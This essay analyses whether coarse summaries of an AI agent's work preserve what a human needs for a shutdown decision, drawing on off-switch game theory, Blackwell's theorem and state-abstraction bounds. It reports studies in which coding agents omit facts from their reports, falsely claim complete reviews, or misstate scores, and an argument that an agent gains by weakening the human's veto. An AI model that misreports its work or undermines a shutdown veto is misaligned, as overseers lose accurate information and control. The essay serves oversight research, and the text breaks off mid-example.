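# Do coarse human-expressible summaries preserve what matters for an AI shutdown decision?

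## What does the human see, and what must she decide?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands, writing new files and reacting to the results. The person who set the task can normally stop it. To decide well whether to do so, she needs to know what the agent has done and is about to do. She usually learns this from a description in ordinary words, often written by the agent itself. Any such description leaves things out, and it may leave out so much that she stops the agent when she should let it run, or the reverse.

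Reading everything instead is seldom possible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers an incident in which roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in everyday work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what coding agents did with what they told the developer at the end, across 5,851 real sessions and 355,942 logged actions. The closing report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log, counted by type of action. Low coverage is acceptable on its own, since nobody wants to hear about every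 file an agent opened. But neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, which is more worrying because the developer could not tell from a thin report that something had gone wrong.

People can miss agent choices that take up little of the log but greatly affect the result. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents work alone for periods ranging from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set the sample size to 20 when the experiment called for 2,000. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples. An agent that drops incomplete records changes which population an analysis describes, and one that changes the evaluation criterion can change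 the conclusion.

### States, summaries and cells

The *fine-grained state* is a full description of the situation in the distinctions that the AI tracks. Those distinctions depend on its *ontology*, the objects, properties and categories an agent uses to describe the world. People have ontologies too, and theirs may differ from the AI's. A *summary* is a description in human concepts. Formally, it is a function that assigns one description to each fine-grained state. There are far more states than descriptions, so many states share the same one. All the states that share a description form a *cell*.

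Suppose an AI that looks after an office's computers is about to run a clean-up script on one of them. It has read the exact version of the operating system, which is either 1.0 or 1.1, but in its message to the manager it gives the version as "1.x". This puts the states "1.0" and "1.1" in one cell, and the message is true in both.

Whether this does any harm depends on the *payoff of continuing*, which is how much better or worse it is to let the AI go on than to switch it off, with switching off set at zero. Suppose the payoff is +3 on version 1.1, where the script works, and −5 on version 1.0, where it does not. (The numbers and the version example come from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which uses them for a different purpose.) A manager who knew the version would stop the script on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. A manager who reads "1.x"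 has to give one answer for both. If the versions are equally likely, the average payoff of continuing is −1, so she stops the script and misses a gain of 3 half the time. If the script were harmless on both versions, the same vague message would do no harm.

Giving switching off a value of zero is only a convention. Stopping a machine halfway through a job may do damage, so Garber and colleagues let the value of the stopped system vary from state to state. The decision then depends on the difference between the value of continuing and the value of stopping, which the payoff of continuing measures.

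The manager has words for both 1.0 and 1.1, so she could ask for the missing digit. She is worse off when the AI's ontology includes a distinction she has no word for, and worse off still when she lacks the concept of the danger, a condition called unawareness.

### The off-switch game

The standard model of a person deciding whether to stop a machine is the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to find out when an AI has reason to leave its off switch alone. The game addresses an old worry that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid shutdown, because a machine that is off can't achieve the goal.

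The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one proposed action whose payoff to the human is $U$. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it does not know $U$ and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human cannot write down her preferences in full, but she can tell whether she wants this particular action. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting her, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell her what it would like to do and wait for her decision. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

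Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +4 with probability three quarters and −8 with probability one quarter. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 3 − 2 = 1. Switching itself off gives 0. If it waits, and the human is rational, she lets it go ahead exactly when the action is good for her, so the robot can expect three quarters of 4, which is 3. Waiting beats the next best choice by 2. In general the gain from waiting for a rational human is

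$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}.$$

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never the worse choice. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The reasoning matches a classical theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. Here, the human's decision whether to switch the robot off gives the robot information about the sign of $U$.

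A robot that is sure of $U$ gains nothing by asking, and once it suspects that she may err, it prefers to decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work this out for a human who makes mistakes, mostly where little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and let the robot's belief about $U$ be a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

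where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her permission follows the payoff. The second is the price of overrulings that would happen even if she pressed the switch at random. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone: the car knows well enough what it should do, the toddler does not, and a big red button would be a mistake.

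Later work has mostly confirmed the role of uncertainty under looser assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) fully characterizes the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different method and also finds that the robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but leaves it alone when the human is fallible only if the robot is uncertain. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent gains from weakening the human's veto if it regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled.

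Another assumption matters more for a person who reads summaries. Garber and colleagues write that the original game "crucially assumes that H knows everything that A does", where H is the human and A the AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that the two may have different information, but their example is a robot that lacks some key fact the human has. The office manager instead lacks a fact that the AI has. She reads "1.x" and gives the same answer whether the machine runs 1.0 or 1.1. The AI can still learn something from her answer about what she wants, but nothing about whether the script suits this computer.

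The original game's mathematics already covers an answer of that kind. If the human's choice does not depend on the payoff, as when lightning cuts the power, waiting is worth some fraction of acting and can never beat the better of acting and switching off. The manager's choice likewise does not depend on the version number. A vague report flattens the slope $\pi'$ much as poor judgement does, even though her judgement is sound. When Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human is fully informed, even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by not waiting for her.

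### Ignorance, omission and misreport

A fact that would have changed the decision can fail to reach the human because the AI does not know it (ignorance), because the AI knows it but the summary omits it (omission), or because the AI reports something false (misreport). Here, the AI "knows" a fact if the fact is in its record or internal state and the AI can use it or produce it on request.

Coarse summaries omit information even when the AI never lies and has missed nothing, because there are fewer possible summaries than states, so some states must share a summary. Better knowledge does not help the AI avoid this. If it tracks more distinctions while the human vocabulary stays the same, the same summaries have to cover more states.

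In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured omission separately from ignorance. They stopped each of 37 programming tasks at four points and asked 4,799 questions about the state of the work. The agent itself answered 93.6% correctly. A language model that read the full record of the run got 92.7%, but the same model got 52.0% when given only the agent's reports to its user and the user's own instructions. The agent could usually state the facts when asked, but its reports often left them out. In one task on Django, a web framework, the agent had worked out that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting from a second device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this condition.

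Much of the missing state might have been irrelevant to any decision, so Xu and colleagues had two language models mark which of a sample of questions a supervisor would care about. On the 125 questions that both marked as relevant, 55.3% of answers based on the reports were correct, compared with 91.4% of those based on the full record. That gap is nearly as wide as the overall one. However, language models judged relevance, the tasks were not a random sample, and nobody in the study had to decide whether to stop an agent. A smaller result seems to me the most telling for the shutdown question. Two human annotators found that the largest share of the lost information, 55% by one estimate and 59% by the other, concerned things that the reports mentioned but without enough detail to answer the question. "1.x" has the same problem, since it is a true description whose cell is too big.

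Real reports mix all three failures. In the runs that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines, agents left at least one required file unread 67.9% of the time. An agent that never opened a file doesn't know what the file contains, but it does know that it never opened it. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either didn't mention the gap or claimed a complete review. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, records one report with both an omission and a misreport. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash stated that two tasks had stayed at a score of zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions that it had noted in the version it delivered.

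*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even when an agent succeeds at its task, its report may misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain. It is hard to measure automatically how often this happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether each claim in a report matched the log. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found that the model accepted the agent's claims far more often than a human reader did. They draw no conclusion from the automated measure.

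If the agent answers honestly, asking it directly shows whether it omitted something or didn't know it. But asking is a limited remedy for omission. Suh and colleagues note that follow-up questions work when users know what they are looking for, and that someone returning to a finished run first has to find out what to ask about.

### What sets shutdown apart

Shutdown is a choice between two options, whereas most uses of a summary are open-ended. Once the state is known, only the sign of the payoff matters, so a summary can in principle leave out nearly everything and still support the decision. If the AI knew the human's preferences as well as she does, a one-word summary, "stop" or "continue", would be enough. The off-switch game assumes it doesn't, so she needs a description of the state to judge its value herself.

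The stakes are also lopsided. Suppose continuing normally gains 1 but in rare states loses 1,000. If a fraction $p$ of the cases in a cell are bad, letting the AI continue has positive expected value only while $(1-p) > 1000p$, or $p < 1/1001$. So the AI should be shut down even when 99.8% of the cases in a cell are ordinary, and a reader who treats the other 0.2% as zero will decide wrongly. For the same reason, an average such as the 52.0% of Xu and colleagues is little help in judging how safe it is to decide from reports, since one lost fact in a thousand may be the one that mattered.

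Finally, one of the two options may be hard to reverse. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions, motivated by the possibility that people permanently lose control of an AI system. This could happen without any hostility from the machine. One route, which the paper takes from the International AI Safety Report, is that an agent's decisions become too complex or too numerous for people to oversee reliably. The paper's model treats shutdown as permanent, but in practice an operator can often restart a stopped program and lose only time, while she cannot recover a deleted archive or take back a leaked password. In such cases, she can stop the system and still decide to continue later, but if she lets it continue, it may be too late to prevent the harm. There are exceptions, such as a system in the middle of a job that is dangerous to abandon.

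A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the human may need to know very little. A simulated agent crosses a grid on which lava has appeared since its training. At each step it either acts or asks, and the simulated human either trusts it or steps in. When she steps in, she does not know where the agent is going and picks at random among the moves that do not lead into lava. After the two had learned when to ask and when to step in, the agent reached its goal without entering the lava. Her picture of the situation was extremely coarse, but the designers had given her the one distinction the decision required, which was whether a move leads into lava.

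## When does a summary keep everything the decision needs?

The message "1.x" omitted information the manager needed because its cell contained one state where she wanted the script to run and another where she did not. If she knows which states each description covers, how likely they are and what continuing is worth in each, a truthful summary is lossless exactly when no cell contains both states where continuing is good for her and states where it is bad.

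To prove this, first suppose no cell is mixed. Then one answer is right for every state in a given cell (either answer is right for a state with zero payoff). By giving that answer, she does as well as someone who sees the full state. Now suppose some cell contains a state $s$ with a positive payoff and a state $t$ with a negative one, and that both can occur. She reads the same words in both, so she has to give the same answer in both. If she lets the AI continue, she suffers the harm whenever $t$ occurs, and if she stops it, she misses the gain whenever $s$ occurs. If she tosses a coin, she incurs some of each loss.

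The same reasoning gives the size of the loss. Write $p(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $u(s)$ for the payoff of continuing in it. For a cell $c$, add up the gains and the harms separately, each weighted by its probability:

$$P_c=\sum_{s\in c,\;u(s)>0} p(s)\,u(s),\qquad N_c=\sum_{s\in c,\;u(s)<0} p(s)\,|u(s)|.$$

Someone who sees the state collects all of $P_c$ and avoids all of $N_c$. A reader of the summary gets $P_c-N_c$ if she continues throughout the cell and 0 if she stops. She takes the better of the two, so she falls short by

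$$P_c-\max(P_c-N_c,\,0)=\min(P_c,\,N_c).$$

Her total loss is the sum of this quantity over all cells. It is zero only if no cell has both gains and harms, which is the same condition as in the test.

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI is moving an office's files to a new server overnight, and at midnight the manager has to decide whether to let it continue. The job is in one of four states.

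| State of the job | Probability | Payoff of continuing | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track and sound | 0.60 | +10 | +6.0 |
| On track, backups corrupted | 0.05 | −100 | −5.0 |
| Delayed but harmless | 0.30 | +4 | +1.2 |
| Delayed and damaging | 0.05 | −60 | −3.0 |

If the manager sees the state, she continues in the two good states and expects 6.0 + 1.2 = 7.2. If she hears nothing, continuing is worth −0.8 on average, so she stops and gets 0.

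Suppose the AI reports only whether the job is "on track" or "delayed". The on-track cell has gains of 6.0 and harms of 5.0, so she continues, expects 1.0 from that cell, and loses 5.0 compared with full information. The delayed cell has gains of 1.2 and harms of 3.0, so she stops and loses the 1.2 in gains. The report is worth 1.0 out of a possible 7.2. Suppose the AI instead reports "harmless" or "damaging". This report also has two possible values and is true in every state, but neither cell contains both gains and harms, so she gets the full 7.2.

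### Information kept and value kept

A report can carry more information and still be worth less for the decision. The "on track / delayed" report carries about twice as much information as the "harmless / damaging" report, but is worth about a seventh as much. The usual measure of information is Shannon entropy, $H=-\sum p\log_2 p$, which is roughly the number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed on average to identify the outcome. The state of the job has an entropy of 1.40 bits. Because a summary is a function of the state, the information it carries about the state equals its own entropy, which is 0.93 bits for "on track / delayed" and 0.47 bits for "harmless / damaging".

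This happens because the formula for entropy does not include payoffs. A two-way summary has higher entropy the more evenly it splits the nights, whatever it is about. "On track / delayed" splits them 65 to 35, while "harmless / damaging" splits them 90 to 10. The gap between how much information a warning carries and how much it is worth to the decision can widen as the danger gets rarer. Suppose again that continuing normally gains 1 but in rare cases loses 1,000, this time on one night in a thousand. That is just often enough that a manager without a warning should stop the job every night. A reliable warning lets her earn 0.999 per night on average, but it carries only about 0.011 bits. An AI that writes its summaries to convey as much as possible about the state of the job would drop this warning before almost anything else.

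Accuracy is no better a guide to a summary's value. Suppose the AI can raise only one alarm on the four-state job. An alarm for corrupted backups and an alarm for damaging delays would each go off on 5% of nights, carry 0.29 bits, and miss damage on 5% of nights. But the backup alarm is worth 4.2 to the manager and the delay alarm only 2.2, because the backup alarm catches the worse failure.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, construct a similar case with noisy signals. There are three states and two actions. One action earns 1 in state 1, the other earns 1 in state 2, and neither earns anything in state 0. The decision maker can look at one of two yes/no signals. Calculated from the probabilities they give, the first signal carries about 0.31 bits about the state and the second about 0.66. Yet the decision maker can earn at most 1/2 on average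 with the first signal and only 3/8 with the second, because much of the second signal's information is about whether the state is 0, where the choice of action makes no difference.

Knowing whether the state is 2 is enough to choose correctly, and both signals are equally good evidence about that. They still differ in value because neither is conclusive and their errors fall on different states. So a designer who has found the right distinction for a shutdown decision still has to ask in which states an imperfect report on it will be wrong.

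### Why a recommendation is not enough

When the AI knows the human's preferences, one word, "continue" or "stop", is enough. The label "harmless" or "damaging" is in effect that same word, and it needs at most one bit, however many states it summarizes.

But the AI then has to know the sign of her payoff in every state. Suppose it does not know whether the person on duty tonight is the manager or an analyst. The analyst keeps her own copies of all the files and needs the server by morning, so she minds delay but not corrupted backups. Continuing is worth +10 to her in both on-track states and −15 in both delayed ones. For her, "on track / delayed" is lossless, but each cell of "harmless / damaging" contains both good and bad states.

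To be lossless for both people, a summary must separate any two states in which either person would decide differently. If the job is on track and sound, both would continue. If the backups are corrupted, only the analyst would. If the job is delayed but harmless, only the manager would, and if it is delayed and damaging, neither would. These are four patterns of answers, so the AI must tell all four states apart. In general, a summary needs one description for each pattern of answers among the people the AI may be serving. Each additional person can double the number of patterns, until every state has its own description.

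The AI could still recommend whatever is best on average. If it thinks the two people are equally likely, the average payoff from continuing is +10 when the job is on track and sound, and negative in the other three states. So it recommends "continue" in that one state and "stop" in the rest.

| What the AI reports | Bits | Worth to the manager | Worth to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
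| "On track" / "delayed" | 0.93 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| "Harmless" / "damaging" | 0.47 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| "Continue" / "stop", from averaged payoffs | 0.97 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Which of the four states holds | 1.40 | 7.2 | 6.5 |

The averaged recommendation does fairly well for both people, but no better than an AI that consults nobody. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the gain from waiting for a rational human is the smaller of the expected gain and the expected harm. The loss in a mixed cell is given by the same expression, except that there the manager cannot tell the states apart, while here the AI cannot tell its possible users apart. When the backups are corrupted, an AI deciding alone would stop and get 0. If it waits for someone who knows about the backups, it gets 10 half the time, a gain of 5. When the job is delayed but harmless, waiting also gains 2. In the other two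 states the manager and the analyst agree, so waiting gains nothing. Averaged over all nights, waiting for an informed human gains 0.85.

An AI that waits but gives only its recommendation gains none of that 0.85. If it says "stop", both people do best to stop, so the outcome is the same as if the AI had decided alone. It gains from their judgement only if it reports whether the problem is the backups or the delay. The AI has a reason to wait because it is uncertain about people's preferences, and that same uncertainty makes its recommendation insufficient by itself.

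A one-bit summary is enough for two possible users if they would give opposite answers in every state, because one of them can reverse it. It is also enough if one of them would give the same answer in every state. But if each would stop the AI in some states and not in others, and they agree about some states and disagree about others, the AI needs at least three different descriptions to serve both. Asking who is on duty would reduce the problem to one bit again. However, the off-switch game assumes that the human cannot write down her preferences in full, so the AI's real uncertainty will be wider than a choice between two known people.

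Designers of decision systems have met the same dependence on preferences. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (Horvitz and Klein, 2013) describes a program that merges states of the world according to how much utility the merger could lose. In one example, engineers are building a robot that collects rubbish in a university department, and want it to recognise as few kinds of room as possible. They first give rubbish collection a weight of 0.9 and unobtrusiveness 0.1, and the program's output lets them treat classrooms, offices and hallways as one category. After an administrator complains that the robot disrupts classes, they reverse the weights. The program then groups the hallway with the stairwell instead of the classroom, so the robot needs new sensors even though the building has not changed. Beeping for help scores 0.8 for rubbish collection in both the classroom and the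 hallway, but its score for unobtrusiveness is 0.8 in the hallway and only 0.1 in the classroom.

### What can anyone know without knowing the payoffs?

The formula $\min(P,N)$ ranks any two summaries when the payoffs are known. Most pairs can't be ranked without knowing the payoffs, but a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell identifies those that can.

In Blackwell's terms, an experiment gives, for each state, a probability distribution over what the observer will see. A summary is an experiment without randomness. Experiment B is a *garbling* of experiment A if someone could produce B's results by scrambling A's results, without looking at the state again. Blackwell proved that A is at least as valuable as B for every set of options, every set of payoffs and every prior belief exactly when B is a garbling of A.

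QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that can be applied to a report on an AI's work. Suppose the report can be reassuring, unclear or alarming, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% if the work is safe, and 10%, 30% and 60% if it is not. If a coin toss replaces every "unclear" with one of the other two words, the new report is right 75% of the time, and nobody can recover the original from it. If safe and unsafe work are equally likely beforehand, "reassuring" raises the probability of safety to 86% in the original report but only to 75% in the new one. A human who needs 80% confidence before she lets the AI continue can therefore act on "reassuring" only if she has the original report.

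One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Anyone who has the better report can scramble it into the worse one and follow whatever rule she would have used with that, so she can do at least as well. Blackwell proved the harder converse for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with a proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

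For summaries without randomness, the theorem's garbling condition holds exactly when one summary merges some of the other's cells and splits none. Shutdown decisions alone show that no weaker condition would do. Suppose summary A puts states $s$ and $t$ in one cell and summary B separates them. Then B is strictly better for a human who gains from continuing in $s$, is harmed by continuing in $t$ and is indifferent everywhere else. Neither "on track / delayed" nor "harmless / damaging" can be formed by merging the other's cells, so each is the better report for someone, as in the examples of the manager and the analyst.

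This gives a rule for changing an AI's reporting vocabulary when its users' payoffs are unknown. Adding a distinction while keeping all the old ones can't worsen the decisions of a human who understands the descriptions, but replacing one distinction with another can, even if the new one carries more information. But a summary that is lossless for every possible set of payoffs has to separate every pair of states, so it no longer summarizes them.

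Entropy fails to rank the two reports for a related reason. QuantEcon gives another condition equivalent to Blackwell's, due to the statistician Morris DeGroot. One experiment is at least as good as another for every decision if it leaves no more expected uncertainty under *every* concave measure of uncertainty. A measure is concave if the uncertainty of an average of two beliefs is at least the average of their uncertainties. Entropy is only one such measure. Another is $\min(P,N)$, which is concave because it is the smaller of two linear functions of the observer's beliefs, and it is the measure that matters for a given shutdown decision.

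### When the human has evidence of her own

A manager usually has other evidence besides the AI's report, such as the time, last week's backup failure or her own test of a file. A lossless summary stays lossless when she uses this evidence, as long as it is only about which of the AI's states holds, because the same answer is right in every state that the summary groups together.

She may instead have evidence about what the states are worth to her. For example, if she knows that the company will discard the old backups tomorrow, she no longer minds if they are corrupted, and her payoffs look like the analyst's. For an AI that doesn't know what she knows, this has the same effect as uncertainty about her preferences, so the report has to suit every payoff that her private knowledge could give her.

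Private evidence can also change the value of a report that leaves something out. If the manager can see from the clock whether the job is late, the value of "on track / delayed" falls from 1.0 to 0. If she can test the backups instead, the report's value rises to 1.8, because the test alone is worth 4.2 and the two together are worth 6.0. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer call two signals complements if, in every decision problem, each is more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each is less valuable. The manager's example covers only one decision, so it shows a weaker form of both effects.

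Blackwell's ranking is more robust. He proved in 1951 that if scrambling the results of one experiment can reproduce another, it still can after both are combined with the same independent evidence. Independence matters when reports are noisy. Suppose the AI reports only the checksum of a backup, a short code computed from a file's contents. The code is meaningless to most people, who would find a vague "probably fine" more useful, but a manager who has the original file's checksum can compare the two and detect any corruption. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, identify when one signal is more valuable than another whatever the person's preferences and other signals. Every result of the better signal must either reveal the state completely or refine what the other signal shows. A summary that keeps all the old distinctions and adds new ones meets this condition,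 so the rule for changing a vocabulary holds even when nobody knows what the human has seen.

### What if the cells are only nearly pure?

Two real situations are seldom worth exactly the same, so a designer may accept a summary that loses a little. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, have worked out how much such a summary loses. Their standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a certain probability. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward from taking the action there and behaving optimally afterwards. *State abstraction* means planning with groups of states instead of single states, and each group is a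 cell.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five types of grouping. One of them merges only states in which every action has the same optimal Q-value, and it costs nothing. For a single shutdown decision this is stricter than necessary, because payoffs of +10 and +4 call for the same answer. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relax the condition and let Q-values within a group differ by up to $\varepsilon$. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a planner that sees only the groups loses at most

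$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with optimal behaviour, whatever state it starts from.

The proof has three parts. First, each group's Q-value is an average over its members, so it stays close to each member's own Q-value. Small errors recur at every later time step, but they add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Second, the planner may underrate the best action by that much and overrate another by the same amount, so a single choice loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. Third, the planner makes such a choice at every time step, which multiplies the bound by a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

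For a single shutdown decision, the formula $\min(P,N)$ gives a tighter bound. If the payoffs in a cell lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other and the human knows their probabilities, her expected loss in that cell is at most $\varepsilon/4$. The worst case is a cell with two equally likely payoffs, $+\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$. In the server example, the on-track payoffs are 110 apart, so the bound for an on-track night is 27.5, while the actual expected loss is 7.7.

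When a problem includes a possible disaster, a fixed relative tolerance in a bound of this kind is far too loose for everyday distinctions. Abel and colleagues measure $\varepsilon$ after rescaling the rewards, so in the original units both the tolerance and the loss grow with the distance between the best and the worst reward. Suppose an ordinary step gains 1 and a disaster loses 1,000. A tolerance of a thousandth of this range is about 1, the whole gain of an ordinary step. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value they use in their experiments, the guarantee then allows a loss of about 800. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the designer would have to merge only states whose Q-values agree to within about 0.00125.

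The guarantee can also be empty. No policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in rescaled units, so at $\gamma=0.95$ the bound rules out nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025. In practice the loss is often much smaller than the bound, and how it grows depends on the problem. In one test problem from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns a reward only at the top, so the planner can ignore the column without losing any value, however wide the grid. In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical Q-values, so exact grouping merged nothing, and looser grouping lowered the value smoothly. In a taxi problem, merging did not reduce performance up to a tolerance of about 0.025, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Abel and colleagues explain that once the grouping hides a fact the taxi needs to reach its goal, the taxi can earn no reward. Shutdown resembles the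 taxi problem more than the random one if a single hidden fact, such as corrupted backups, can reverse the correct decision.

A designer might instead merge states that look alike step by step, with similar immediate rewards and similar chances of moving to each group of states. That seems closer to what an AI does when it describes its work accurately without knowing what the human wants. Abel and colleagues prove a bound for this too, but a much weaker one:

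$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\bigr)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. For 100 states and $\gamma=0.95$ it is about 1,900 times the bound for similar Q-values. These are upper limits, and the real losses may be far lower. But a description that is nearly right about each step comes with a much weaker guarantee than one that is nearly right about what continuing is worth.

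Abel and colleagues acknowledge that one often has to solve the whole problem to know which states have equal Q-values, and by then grouping them simplifies little. They solved each test problem before building its groups. An AI that writes a lossless summary for a shutdown decision faces a similar difficulty. It has to know whether each state's value to the human is above or below zero, which is the judgement that the off-switch game leaves to her.

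### The most that a knowledgeable human can lose

All the bounds for state abstraction grow with the size of the possible harm. But if a human can switch the AI off, her loss in a cell is $\min(P,N)$, which is never more than $P$, so the most she can lose from a coarse summary is the gains she forgoes by stopping.

Suppose corrupted backups cost the manager 100,000 instead of 100. The harms in the on-track cell rise from 5 to 5,000, while its gains stay at 6. If her only report is "on track" or "delayed", she now stops the job in both cases, where before she stopped it only for "delayed". She loses the full 7.2 that the job could have earned her, but she loses no more than that however much worse the corruption becomes, because the AI's failures can't hurt her if she always stops the job.

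The protection holds only on average. With the original payoffs, one on-track night in thirteen ends in a loss of 100, but she still lets the job continue on those nights because the gains on the other twelve outweigh it. The protection also requires that she can stop the AI in time and that the payoffs include whatever she loses by stopping it. Above all, she has to know what the cell contains. If she did not know that "on track" could include corrupted backups, she would expect a gain of 10 from every such night and let the job continue, whether the loss from corruption was 100 or 100,000.

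## Does a finer summary make the AI more willing to wait for the human?

So far the AI has described the job and left the decision to the manager. In the off-switch game it can also go ahead or switch itself off without asking her, and an AI that shares her goals will do so whenever that is better for her on average. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human a finer view, or the AI a larger vocabulary, can make the AI wait for the human's decision less often, even though neither change ever lowers the best result the two can reach together.

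### The game with private information

Their Partially Observable Off-Switch Game keeps the moves of the original game, but each player observes something about the state that the other may not know. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. In the examples below, the payoff is zero if the action does not go ahead.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a move for every observation a player might have. An *optimal policy pair* is a human policy and an AI policy that together have the highest expected payoff of any such pair. Garber and colleagues mostly study optimal pairs, so when the AI fails to wait in their examples, the cause is not selfishness or bad reasoning.

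In the first example, the File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files and the AI writes code to do it. Only the human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0.

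| Human sees | AI sees legacy code | AI sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the human stops it, and +2 on version 2.0, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. Legacy code yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, the human prevents the crash on version 1.0 and allows the +5 on version 2.0. The total is 7 over four equally likely states, so the expected payoff is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does better.

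The AI acts alone on legacy code even though the human is perfectly rational and knows something the AI does not. If the AI asked her, she would refuse on version 1.0, because she could not tell the harmless legacy code from the modern code that crashes her computer.

### When the AI can always wait

The AI loses nothing by always waiting if its observation is *redundant*, meaning it adds no information about the state beyond what the human has observed, as in the original off-switch game. Garber and colleagues show that this holds even if the human doesn't know the full state. If the human's observation is redundant instead, the AI never needs to wait.

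The AI can also make its observation redundant by reporting it to the human. If it has at least as many messages as possible observations, then in at least one optimal pair of policies it always waits. In the File Deletion Game, the two words "legacy" and "modern" are enough to tell the human the whole state. She then lets the code run in the two good cases, and the expected payoff rises to 2. Conversely, if she can tell the AI everything she has observed, it never needs to wait for her.

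An AI that tracks far more distinctions than its user has words for cannot give each one its own message. It can manage with fewer messages if some of its observations call for the same answer as each other, whatever the human has seen, because those observations can share a message without making the decision worse. This is the earlier requirement of one description for each pattern of answers, with the human's private observation in place of her unknown preferences.

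### A finer view for the human

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant of the file game, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI's code is either type A, which suits 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which suits 1.1 and 2.0. The six combinations are equally likely. Type B has a payoff of −5 on 1.0 and +3 on 1.1, as in the office manager's script, but here the human observes the version and the AI does not.

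| Version | Code of type A | Code of type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit, "1.x" or "2.x". On "1.x" the average payoff is negative, so she stops the code, and on "2.x" she allows it. If the AI always waits, the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running type A at once would bring in 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 where waiting brings in 3, and for type B the figures are 1 and 3. So the AI waits with both types. (The written proof gives the expected payoff as 2/3 at this point, but the figure that goes with it gives 1, as does the sum.)

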